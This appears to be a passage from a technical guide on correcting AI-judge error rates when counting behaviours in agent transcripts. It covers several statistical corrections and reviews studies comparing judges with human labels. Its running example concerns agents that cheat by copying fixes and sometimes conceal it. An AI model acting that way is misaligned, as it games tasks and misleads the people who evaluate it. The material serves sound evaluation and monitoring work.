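B seems to cheat 45% more often than A, although their true rates are equal. With 1,000 runs from each agent, a standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.02. More runs would make the false difference look more certain, because the test accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's errors.

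Differential error can also hide or reverse a real difference. If A's true rate were 8% and everything else stayed the same, the measured rates would be 9.0% for A and 9.3% for B.

A judge that agrees closely with human labels can still rank two agents in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with 97% agreement can overstate or understate any true rate between 3% and 97% by as much as 3 points. If two agents' true rates are less than 6 points apart, the judge can reverse their order by overstating the lower rate and understating the higher one.

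### Inverting the formula

If the analyst knows the judge's recall and specificity, solving the formula for θ recovers the true rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the judge above, it gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 2%. It fails when J is 0 because a judge that flags honest runs as often as cheating ones provides no information about the true rate, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains.

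The analyst has to measure recall and specificity on a validation set, and for rare behaviours a small error in specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. If the analyst measures specificity as 0.98 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate is 3.1% instead of 2%. At 0.96 it is 0.9%, and at 0.95 it is negative. Errors in recall matter much less. Measuring recall as 0.80 instead of 0.90 gives a corrected rate of 2.3%.

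The variance of the corrected rate, as Lee and colleagues write it, has a term for each of the three measurements:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × rec(1 − rec)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of rows that only the judge has read, m₀ is the number of honest runs in the validation set, and m₁ is the number of cheats in it. Suppose people label 500 randomly chosen runs in addition to the 10,000, and find 10 cheats. Treating recall and specificity as exactly known gives a 95% interval of 2% ± 0.5 points. Including the uncertainty in both widens it to ± 1.8 points. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the specificity term, so having the judge read more transcripts would barely narrow the interval.

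Several standard methods wrongly treat both rates as known. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes three of them. It also reports that Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for the uncertainty but performs poorly because it uses a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate recall, and does the same for specificity. In this example, the adjusted interval runs from about 0 to 4.1%.

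The analyst could also ignore the judge and report the human labels alone. Ten cheats in 500 runs gives 2% ± 1.2 points, a narrower interval than the corrected judge provides. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction improves on human labels alone, assuming a large validation set and unlimited judge labels. Even with recall and specificity both at 0.97, it does so only if the behaviour occurs in at least 3.4% of runs.

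### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's average over all rows and subtracts its average error on a random sample that people have labelled:

estimate = (judge's rate on the n rows) − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 4.74% of the 10,000 runs. On the 500 labelled runs, it flags 25, while people find 12 cheats. Its average error is 13/500, or 2.6 percentage points, so the estimated cheating rate is 4.74 − 2.6 ≈ 2.1%. The analyst doesn't need to calculate recall or specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proves that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the judge, provided the human-labelled runs are a random sample of the same population.

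The variance has two parts:

Var = p(1 − p)/n + Var(judge's label − human label)/m

where m is the number of human-labelled rows. The first part shrinks as the judge reads more, but the second depends on how often the judge is wrong. With the true rates from the first example, the judge errs on 3.1% of runs, while only 2% of runs contain cheating. Its errors therefore vary more than the behaviour itself, and the interval is ± 1.6 points, still wider than with human labels alone.

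A later version of the method, called PPI++, solves this by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the n rows − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is 0.36, close to the judge's precision of 0.38, because only 38% of flags are right and each should therefore count as roughly 0.38 of a cheat. With the counts above, people found cheating in 2.4% of the sample, and the judge flagged 5% of the sample but only 4.74% of the other runs. This suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of cheats than the other runs, so the estimate falls to 2.4 + 0.36 × (4.74 − 5) = 2.3%.

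These are the 95% margins for a true rate of 2%, with 10,000 judged runs and 500 human labels:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Judge's rate, uncorrected (4.7%) | ± 0.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, recall and specificity treated as known | ± 0.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen with their uncertainty | ± 1.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ± 1.6 |
| Human labels alone | ± 1.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ± 1.0 |

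The two narrowest intervals leave out most of the uncertainty, and the first doesn't contain the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ordering of the corrected methods holds generally. In large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. With the best λ, it has the smallest variance that any standard method can achieve for yes/no labels. In the paper's simulations with a recall and specificity of only 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

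All these margins rely on a normal approximation, which is rough when the sample contains only ten cheats. The proof that the estimate is unbiased also assumes a fixed λ, but the analyst has to estimate the best λ from the data.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

In the example, 500 human labels plus the judge give an estimate as precise as about 730 human labels alone. If GPT-6 Astra had these error rates, the $6,550 it costs to judge 10,000 transcripts would buy as much precision as about 230 more human labels, which works out to about $29 per label. Judging a million more transcripts would leave the margin of error at ± 1.0 points, while increasing the number of human labels from 500 to 2,000 would cut it to ± 0.5.

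Dorner and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

however many rows it reads. In the example, ρ² is 0.33 and the limit is 1.49. Their main theorem says that ρ² is at most 0.5, and the gain therefore at most a factor of two, when the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model being evaluated. They had new models in mind, which may be better at a task than the judge that grades them.

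The theorem also covers rare misbehaviour. If the score is the share of honest runs, the agents in the example score 98%, while the judge agrees with people on 96.9% of runs. The theorem's condition holds because the judge errs on 3.1% of runs and only 2% contain cheating. If 10% of runs contained cheating, the same judge would err on only 3.7% of them all, so the condition would no longer hold, and adding the judge could help as much as almost tripling the number of human labels.

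Agreement with people doesn't by itself show how many human labels a judge can save. Suppose 2% of runs involve cheating and a judge flags 2% of runs at random. The judge agrees with people on 96.1% of runs, and the share it flags matches the true rate on average, but it saves no labels because its flags are unrelated to cheating.

The limit assumes yes/no labels, human labels on a uniform random sample, and an unbiased method that uses no other information about the rows. Dorner and colleagues note that a judge can save more when judging is much easier than the task. This may apply to some questions about transcripts, since checking whether an agent ran the tests is easier than fixing the bug. Numerical scores help somewhat, but in their experiments the gain stayed below a factor of two for the strongest models. Choosing which rows people label can help more when the behaviour is rare.

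### Regressions and unequal sampling

Analysts often want to know what predicts cheating, such as the length of the run, the kind of task or the tools available. A regression on the judge's labels mixes these predictors with predictors of the judge's mistakes. Suppose cheating occurs in 2% of both short and long runs, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of honest short runs and 5% of honest long ones. With a recall of 0.9 in both groups, the apparent rates are 2.8% and 6.7%, so long runs would appear 3.9 percentage points more likely to involve cheating.

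Design-based supervised learning, from Egami and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replaces the judge's label for each row with a corrected value that can go into the regression:

corrected value = judge's label + (R / π) × (human label − judge's label)

R is 1 if a person labelled the row and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the row would be chosen for human labelling. Rows that nobody labelled keep the judge's label. Suppose π is 0.5 for flagged runs. If a person checks an honest run that the judge flagged, its value becomes 1 + (0 − 1)/0.5 = −1. On average, half of the false flags stay at 1 and half become −1, so their mean is 0, the correct value for honest runs.

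Prediction-powered inference can also estimate regression coefficients, and *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes it as closely related to design-based supervised learning. The latter adds two practical advantages. The analyst can calculate the corrected values once and use them in different regressions, and the sampling probabilities may differ between rows as long as the analyst knows them and none is zero. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that, on four datasets of short texts, design-based supervised learning usually did better than prediction-powered inference but was less consistent.

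Unequal sampling helps because the judge's mistakes are concentrated among its flags. In the first example, 294 of the 474 flags are wrong, compared with 20 of the 9,526 unflagged runs. If people label half of the flagged runs and 3% of the others, they read about 520 runs, and the margin for the overall cheating rate falls to ± 0.7 points. Uniform sampling without a judge would need about 1,700 human labels to match that margin. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply here because it assumes uniform sampling.

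Each of the 20 cheats that the judge missed has only a 3% chance of selection, so more than half of such samples would contain none of them. In those samples, both the estimate and its calculated margin would be too small. If people labelled only flagged runs, the missed cheats would have no chance of selection.

### Reusing validation labels

Human labels are expensive, so an analyst may want to use last month's labels to correct this month's count. Suppose the cheating rate has fallen from 10% last month to 2% this month, while the judge's recall and specificity haven't changed. The judge overstated last month's rate by 1.7 points. Subtracting that from the judge's estimate of 4.7% for this month gives 3.0%, which is 1.5 times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 2%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its wider intervals because it requires only the judge's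 recall and specificity to stay the same, not the prevalence.

However, recall can change too. If last month's agents copied fixes openly and this month's do it more subtly, the judge may catch a smaller share of the copying, and using last month's recall to correct this month's rate would make it too low.

The same problem arises when an analyst uses one set of error rates for two agents. In the differential-error example, the average false-positive rate across both agents is 3.5%. Correcting both agents' results with that rate and the recall of 0.9 changes A's apparent rate from 6.4% to 3.4% and B's from 9.3% to 6.6%. This makes the comparison worse, because B now seems to cheat about twice as often as A, although both true rates are 5%.

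*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing error rates in this way multiplies any mismatch by 1/J. The effect is mild here because J is about 0.87, but a J of 0.3 would more than triple the mismatch. In one test on biology questions, a shared correction turned a true lead of 4.8 points into an apparent deficit of 33. Prediction-powered inference has the same problem if the labels come from another agent, because it then needs λ = 1/J, which makes it the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

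The analyst can fix this by labelling a random sample from each agent and correcting each rate separately, which doubles the labelling for two agents. Fiedler recommends comparing J between the agents before sharing any labels, but J is a weak test for rare behaviours. With 500 labels per agent in the example, the difference in J is 0.03 ± 0.17, which is too uncertain to reveal the problem. Most of that margin comes from recall, which is estimated from only 25 cheats per agent. The false-positive rates differ by 3 ± 2.3 percentage points, which is enough to reveal it, so the analyst should compare recall and specificity separately.

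*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate and can let them vary between groups of outputs. The method still requires some information about how the rates differ.

### Chained conditions

Many queries use one judge's output as another's input. For example, the first judge might flag runs with copied fixes, and the second might read only those runs and decide whether the agent concealed the copying. If each has a recall of 0.9 and their misses are independent, together they find 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the concealed copying. To reach 90% overall, each would need a recall of about 0.95.

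Sanmartino, Papotti and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems* why multiplying the two judges' recalls can fail. The first judge has to perform well on the rows that meet both conditions, and its average recall doesn't guarantee that. Suppose 200 agents copied a fix and 50 of them concealed it. The first judge catches all 150 agents who copied openly but only 30 of the 50 concealers. Its recall is 180 out of 200, or 0.9, as before. If the second judge recognises 27 of those 30, the chain finds 27 of the 50 concealers, or 54%, instead of the 81% expected from multiplying the recalls.

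Two judges can also wrongly flag the same runs. The first judge also passes 294 honest runs to the second. If the second wrongly flags 3% of everything it should reject, it adds about 13 false flags to the 27 true ones, and 67% of the final flags are right. But whatever made the 294 honest runs look suspicious to the first judge may also mislead the second. If the second flags 20% of them, the share of final flags that are right falls to about 30%.

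Other chains pass on text instead of a selection of rows. One model may summarise each transcript for another to classify. If the summary leaves out the command that copied the fix, the second judge can't find it, however accurate it is. Measuring that judge's recall on good summaries would not detect such omissions.

Sanmartino and colleagues' system, Stretto, runs a sample through the whole chain and compares only the final results with the reference labels. They also tested a version of LOTUS's optimiser that divided the overall target evenly between the steps. This version was supposed to miss each target in at most 5% of queries, but it missed the recall target in 7.6% and the precision target in 7.1%. The reference labels in these tests were the outputs of the largest models, though Stretto can use human labels instead.

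An analyst can do the same by treating the chain as one judge. People label a random sample of the original rows, including rows the first step rejected, and the corrections above then apply to the final labels. Separate labels for each step still help show which step causes the errors.

### Reporting a rate with a valid interval

Under Fiedler's checklist, a report should state whether the rate is corrected, by which method, and whether the compared models share validation labels. It should also give the judge's recall and specificity with intervals, and list which sources of chance the main interval includes. For the running example, a report might give the judge's 474 flags in 10,000 runs, the 500 randomly chosen human labels, and a corrected rate of 2% with an interval from 1% to 3%. It should add that the recall estimate is based on ten cheats. The judge caught nine of them, which is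 compatible with a recall from about 0.6 to 0.98.

The report should also state what the interval is meant to contain. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many records a judge would accept by scoring up to 1,000 of them with a faster classifier instead of running the judge. In tests on customers whose data had not been used to fit the system, the 90% intervals contained the judge's count 92% of the time. Like a cascade's guarantee, these intervals are relative to the judge's labels. The corrections above instead estimate the rate based on human labels, which they treat as correct. If people overlook the same subtle cheats as the judge, the corrected rate will be too low as well.

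SignalCount's results also show why an analyst should validate each rubric separately. The classifier's probabilities were almost right when averaged over all records, but the estimated counts were about 15% too high in total. Errors in opposite directions on different criteria had partly cancelled out in the average. Similarly, a judge's average recall over twenty rubrics could be high even if its recall is poor on the one that a report depends on.

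When a sample contains no cases, the usual formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, which is far too narrow. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues instead set the upper limit at the rate where a sample would still have a 10% chance of containing no cases, which is about 2.3 divided by the sample size. If people read 200 randomly chosen runs and find no cheating, the upper limit is 1.2%. If only the judge reads them and it flags none, that limit applies to the rate at which it flags runs, and with a recall of 0.5 the true rate of cheating could be as high as 2.3%.

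## Studies that compare judges with human labels on agent transcripts

The corrections in the previous section require the judge's recall and specificity, which take human labels to measure. Several research groups have collected such labels for agent transcripts. Most labelled whether the agent completed its task. Task completion is easier to define than cheating or overselling, so judges may do worse on those behaviours than these results suggest.

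In each study, people and judges label the same transcripts. If two or more people label each transcript independently, the researchers can also measure how often people agree with each other. Without that figure, a judge's 90% agreement with people is hard to interpret. If people agree with each other 99% of the time, the judge is making many mistakes, but if people agree with each other only 90% of the time, the question may be unclear.

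An early example is *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which covers web-browsing agents. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Experts reviewed 1,302 transcripts from five web benchmarks for success, side effects and repetitive actions. Twelve judges, built from three designs and four models, labelled the same transcripts. The judges mostly worked from the browser's final state, sometimes together with the agent's thoughts and actions. On the one subset with two sets of human labels, the annotators agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

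### Thirty judges on 931 phone transcripts

Wang and colleagues built MobileJudgeBench, a dataset of 931 transcripts of agents operating Android phones. Four agents attempted 289 tasks, which came from six existing benchmarks and involved 68 apps. Each transcript includes a screenshot, the action and the agent's reasoning for every step. Two to four graduate students, from a group of nine, independently judged whether each run had succeeded. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and the students settled disagreements by discussion. According to the final labels, 52.8% of the runs succeeded.

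Wang and colleagues ran six judging methods with each of five models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.6V and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They adapted five of the methods from existing benchmarks and wrote the sixth as a simple baseline. For the baseline, they used a short prompt with instructions to judge the outcome, to accept success partway through the run, and to be neither too strict nor too lenient.

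| Method | What the judge reads | Accuracy across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Actions and up to 48 screenshots | 84.9–90.9% |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with taps marked on them | 80.1–90.6% |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, its list of elements and a summary of the steps | 82.8–89.3% |
| AndroidArena | Actions and screen contents as text | 79.0–88.2% |
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its list of elements | 76.4–83.8% |
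| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against a list of sub-goals that a model wrote | 78.1–83.7% |

The elaborate methods gave no consistent advantage over the baseline, which was the most accurate method with three of the models and came within 1.2 percentage points of the best with the other two. Over the whole grid, method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and model explained 21%. But most of the method's share came from the two A3 methods, which did worst. Without them, method explained 11% and model 49%. An analyst who already has a reasonable prompt will therefore probably gain more from a better model than from a more complicated procedure.

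The judge's accuracy also depended on how much of the run it saw. The baseline with GPT-5-mini was 87.1% accurate with three full-size screenshots per run, 89.6% with eight smaller ones and 90.8% with up to 48. When Wang and colleagues shrank the screenshots to keep the cost constant as they added more, accuracy was 91.2% with 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution, but 86.6% with 192 at a sixty-fourth. Adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised accuracy by 1.7 points with GPT-5-mini but did not raise it with Qwen.

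Only 12 of the 931 runs have more than 48 screenshots, so the baseline saw nearly everything the agent saw. Accuracy on these short phone transcripts is weak evidence of how well a judge would find the one command in a 60,000-token coding transcript that reveals the agent copied the fix.

### Which measure predicts a correct count

Analysts usually need a judge's counts and rankings more than its individual labels, so Wang and colleagues tested which measure of label quality predicts accurate counts. They calculated the success rate for each of 24 pairs of an agent and a benchmark, once from the human labels and once from each judge's labels. For each of the 30 judges, they measured how closely its ranking of the pairs matched the human ranking, and how far its success rates were from the human ones on average.

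Across the 30 judges, F1 had the highest rank correlation with ranking quality, at 0.90. A correlation of 1 would mean that a judge with a higher F1 always ranked the entries better. Accuracy (0.89) and balanced accuracy (0.87) did about as well, and the intervals overlap too much to tell which of the three is the best predictor. Balanced accuracy was the best predictor of correct success rates. Precision did not predict ranking quality, with a correlation of 0.00, or correct success rates.

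For four of the judges, the reported success rate is the rate in the human labels, 52.8%, multiplied by the judge's recall and divided by its precision.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it reports | Average error per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 essential states, GPT-5-mini | 92.3% | 63.8% | 37% | 15.9 points |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL | 73.3% | 98.2% | 71% | 17.3 points |
| Simple baseline, Gemini 3 Flash | 87.6% | 96.3% | 58% | 6.4 points |
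| AgentRewardBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.3% | 87.4% | 52% | 4.2 points |

The A3 judge had the highest precision of all 30 judges, but it rejected more than a third of the real successes. The five most precise judges all had a recall below 79%. In this grid, high precision was mostly a sign that a judge rarely labels a run a success and therefore undercounts successes.

The most accurate judge in the table isn't the best at estimating success rates. The Gemini baseline labels 90.9% of runs correctly, compared with 87.2% for the AgentRewardBench judge with Claude, yet its rate estimates have a larger average error. Most of its mistakes are false successes, which inflate the estimated rate. The Claude judge makes about as many false successes as false failures, so they roughly cancel, but only because about half of these runs succeeded. On a benchmark where few runs succeed, the Claude judge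 would overcount successes.

Precision still matters to an analyst who plans to use the individual flagged runs, for example to read them or train a model on them. Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure because they had training in mind. Wang and colleagues used judges to reward an agent during training. Two judges had the same accuracy, 88.8%, but precisions of 93.7% and 80.2%. The agent trained with the more precise judge scored 2.7 points higher on the easy tasks at its best checkpoint, but the two agents tied on the full task set at the end of training, so this is weak evidence that precision helps.

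The ranking results are better than they would be in most real comparisons. The best judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, but the 24 entries had success rates from 14% to 89%, so a judge could misjudge many runs and still correctly rank entries that far apart. Analysts more often compare agents on the same tasks, where success rates can be much closer. On B-MoCA, one of the six benchmarks, human labels gave three of the agents success rates of 51.6%, 51.5% and 50.0%. A judge with an average error of 4 points could rank these three in any order.

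### Two models with opposite errors

A model can misjudge the same transcript under nearly every judging method. Wang and colleagues collected the runs on which at least four of the five methods from existing benchmarks gave the wrong answer. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, of which 30 were successes that the judges rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78, of which 71 were failures that the judges accepted. Only 22 runs appeared on both lists.

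The causes of the errors also differed. GPT-5-mini most often relied on the final screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier (12 runs). Qwen most often overlooked a condition in the task, such as finding the *nearest* car park, or accepted half-finished work (27 runs each). Both models also accepted screens that merely looked right.

Such mistakes can cause differential error. Suppose one agent tends to leave the last part of a task undone, while another tends to finish the task and then move to a different screen. Qwen would overrate the first agent, and GPT-5-mini would underrate the second. An analyst who used only one of these judges could mistake the judge's errors for a difference between the agents.

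The direction of a judge's errors depends on the method as well as the model. GPT-5-mini was strict when it was given only the last screenshot, with a recall of 61.9% and a specificity of 93%. It was slightly lenient when it was given all the screenshots and the SPA-Bench prompt, with a recall of 95.5% and a specificity of 85%. An analyst who changes the model, prompt or input therefore has to measure recall and specificity again.

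### How close can a judge get to people?

The best judge in MobileJudgeBench agrees with the final human labels, which several people reached together, 90.9% of the time. Two annotators' first answers agree with each other 88.4% of the time. The second figure doesn't measure how often one annotator agrees with the final labels, so comparing the two doesn't show that the judge is more accurate than a person.

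It is fairer to compare the judges' accuracy with a typical annotator's, which can be estimated from how often two annotators disagree. When two people give different answers to a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If the final labels are correct, a disagreement rate of 11.6% means that at least 5.8% of the individual answers are wrong, so a typical annotator is right at most 94.2% of the time. If the annotators' mistakes are independent, a typical annotator is right 93.8% of the time. The best judge is about 3 points less accurate than that, and most of the 30 judges are further behind.

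The same arithmetic gives the highest score a judge can get. If only one such annotator had labelled each run, even a perfect judge would have scored no more than about 94%, because it would be marked wrong whenever the annotator made a mistake. Labels from several people raise this limit, but nobody knows by how much, because a mistake that all the annotators share produces no disagreement.

On the tasks from AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks, the benchmark's own scripts, which check the state of the phone, matched the human labels 94.6% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the simple baseline with GPT-5-mini. When a script and a human label disagreed, either could be wrong. Wang and colleagues still used the scripts as the ground truth when they measured their trained agents' performance.

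Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, provide a second case. Their benchmark tests agents that read images and then act through software tools, and a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 decides whether each run succeeded. To validate it, three experts independently labelled the same 100 transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts. They worked from the instructions and evidence that the judge had, so a disagreement can't come from one side having more information. (In MobileJudgeBench, by contrast, people could step through every screenshot while some of the judges saw only the last.)

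The judge matched the majority of the three experts on 86 of the 100 transcripts, with a kappa of 0.709. Pairs of experts had an average kappa of 0.782, and Ma and colleagues describe the judge as close to this ceiling. But this again compares the judge with a joint label and the experts with each other. Pairs of experts agreed on 89.3% of transcripts on average, so the three experts were split on 16 transcripts and unanimous on 84. One expert disagreed with the majority in each split, so the average expert matched the majority on about 95 transcripts. Each expert's own vote counted towards that majority, which raises the experts' figure a little, but this seems unlikely to explain the 9-point gap between the experts and the judge.

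### What 100 transcripts can show

Papers that introduce a benchmark often validate the judge on a sample of about this size and report a single percentage. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether phone agents can carry out vague requests, such as booking the user's usual restaurant, the way a particular user would want. Claude Sonnet 5 judges each run against a list of criteria, about five per task on average. On 100 transcripts, it agreed with human labels on 95.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.89). On whether the agent had met all the criteria, it agreed on 97% of the transcripts (kappa 0.94).

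These are among the best results in any of these studies, but a sample of 100 transcripts leaves them imprecise. If a judge matches people on 95 of 100 transcripts, the 95% interval for its true agreement runs from about 89% to 98%. For 97 matches, it is about 92% to 99%. The criteria give roughly 500 data points, but these contain less information than 500 separate transcripts would, because criteria for the same transcript depend on the same evidence. One misread screenshot can cause errors on several of them.

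On the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 completed 47.7% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 39.2%, and Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36.2% each. Dorner and colleagues' bound implies that a judge with 97% agreement can, in the worst case, reverse the ranking of two agents less than 6 points apart, such as Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. If the true agreement is 92%, the judge could reverse gaps of up to 16 points, including Opus 5's lead over each of the other three agents. The worst case is unlikely because nearly all the judge's errors would have to favour one agent, but 100 transcripts spread over several agents are too few to rule out a weaker bias of this kind.

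Ning and colleagues also had only one person label each transcript, with two annotators labelling 50 each, so the judge's agreement with the labels can't be compared with agreement between humans. High agreement between the judge and one annotator could mean that the criteria are clear, which seems plausible here because many of them concern concrete facts such as the time of a reservation, but it doesn't show how often a second annotator would have disagreed.

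Ma and colleagues' validation is more informative because they report the two kinds of error separately for each of four judges. The experts passed 44 of the 100 transcripts by majority vote.

| Judge | Agreement with majority | Kappa | Failures it passed | Successes it failed | Share it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.741 | 17.9% | 6.8% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.709 | 3.6% | 27.3% | 34% |
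| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.677 | 16.1% | 15.9% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.578 | 3.6% | 40.9% | 28% |

Qwen and Claude agree with the human labels at almost the same rate, but the success rate is 51% with Qwen's labels and 34% with Claude's. A paper that reported only agreement would omit this 17-point difference. Using GPT-5.4 as the judge would lower the measured success rate by more than a third, although its kappa is in the range that researchers often call moderate to substantial.

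Ma and colleagues chose Claude as the judge because it seldom passes a failed run, and they advise readers to treat the benchmark's success rates as lower bounds. This is reasonable for most agents, but the size of the shortfall depends on the agent. The Rogan–Gladen correction, applied with the judge's recall of 72.7% and specificity of 96.4%, raises the best agent's success rate from the reported 48.8% to about 65% but leaves the weakest agent's at 11.6%. At that rate, the judge wrongly passes about as many runs as it wrongly fails, and it would overstate the success rate of an even weaker agent. The judge's strictness therefore shrinks the gap between the best and weakest agents from about 54 points to 37.

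Even this correction is rough, because the recall is estimated from only 44 successes and has a 95% interval of about 58% to 84%. The correction also assumes that the judge is equally strict with every agent. The sample contains 20 transcripts from each of five agents, so at a 44% success rate, the recall for any one agent would be estimated from about nine successes.

### Judging single steps

A judge can also label each step of a run, which would let an analyst query for the step where an agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 67,000 human labels on the steps of 305 runs in which agents used a Linux desktop. The paper divides the tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as adding a chart to a spreadsheet. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether the environment made that subgoal feasible, whether the step made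 progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer labelled the same steps before seeing the annotator's work. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.847 for feasibility to 0.987 for the choice of subgoal.

The judges were three OpenAI models, each reading a whole run in one call. Models from other companies couldn't accept hundreds of screenshots at once. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a judge can't score well just by always giving the more common answer.

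| | Subgoal pursued | Feasible | Progress | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 |

The strongest judge was close to human performance on which subgoal the agent was pursuing and whether the agent completed it, but far below it on the other two questions. The feasibility score of 61.9 is weaker than it looks, because people marked only 15.3% of cases as infeasible and a judge that always answered "feasible" would score about 46. Sol with maximum reasoning answered "infeasible" in only 5.1% of cases, so it found at most a third of the infeasible ones.

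Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective, since an option may look unavailable until the agent opens the right menu. Subjectivity can explain only part of the gap, because the human reviewer, who followed the same guidelines, scored above 90 on both.

Longer reasoning raised Sol's score for completion from 67.8 to 94.3 but lowered its score for feasibility from 67.5 to 61.9, because the model became even less likely to label a subgoal infeasible. A reasoning setting tuned on one question could therefore make the labels worse on another.

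The scoring rule somewhat inflates the results in the later columns. A step counts towards feasibility only if the judge identified the right subgoal, towards progress only if feasibility was also right, and towards completion only if progress was right. If the judge overlooks progress on a step that completed a subgoal, that step is left out of the completion score. Scores for whole runs avoid this problem. Sol with maximum reasoning gave the correct final status for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for the reviewer and 91.2% for Luna. Judging all 305 runs with Sol cost about $250, or 82 cents per run, while Luna cost about 5 cents per run. Luna may be good enough for counting completed subgoals, but even Sol is unreliable for queries about where agents get stuck.

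### Locating errors

TRAIL, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether judges can find the errors in a run, name their type and say where they occurred. People labelled 841 errors in its 148 traces, using more than 20 categories such as formatting errors, resource abuse and goal deviation. The traces come from agents answering research questions in the GAIA benchmark and from an agent fixing software in SWE-bench. The SWE-bench traces are much longer.

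Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) report newer scores in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. They work at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools, and they tested their own system, so their comparison deserves some caution. The category score below is a weighted F1. The location score is the share of reported errors that fall on a span where people also marked an error, and the joint score is the share that match in both location and type.

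| | Category, GAIA | Location, GAIA | Joint, GAIA | Category, SWE-bench | Location, SWE-bench | Joint, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 0.389 | 0.546 | 0.183 | 0.148 | 0.238 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 0.434 | 0.292 | 0.146 | 0.504 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4, Deepchecks' system | 0.547 | 0.823 | 0.616 | 0.698 | 0.860 | 0.638 |

The Gemini scores come from the original TRAIL paper. When GPT-5.4 read a whole SWE-bench trace at once, it was moderately good at recognising the kinds of error in it, but 93% of the locations it gave were wrong. It couldn't process 22.6% of the SWE-bench traces because they exceeded its context window.

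Deepchecks' system uses the same model but calls it separately for each span, plus a few times for the whole run. This raised the location score on SWE-bench from 0.070 to 0.860. A plausible reason is that the inputs are shorter, since each span-level call covers a single span whose location is already known. The system makes many more calls, so a run of 100 steps becomes 100 rows in the cost formula, although each row is much shorter than the whole transcript.

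The improvement matters to an analyst only as far as the scores measure what the analyst needs. The location and joint scores are forms of precision, so an error that the system fails to report doesn't lower them. The joint score on GAIA can therefore be higher than the category score, which does count missed errors. A second model also translates the system's findings into TRAIL's categories, whereas the whole-trace judges had to use the categories directly.

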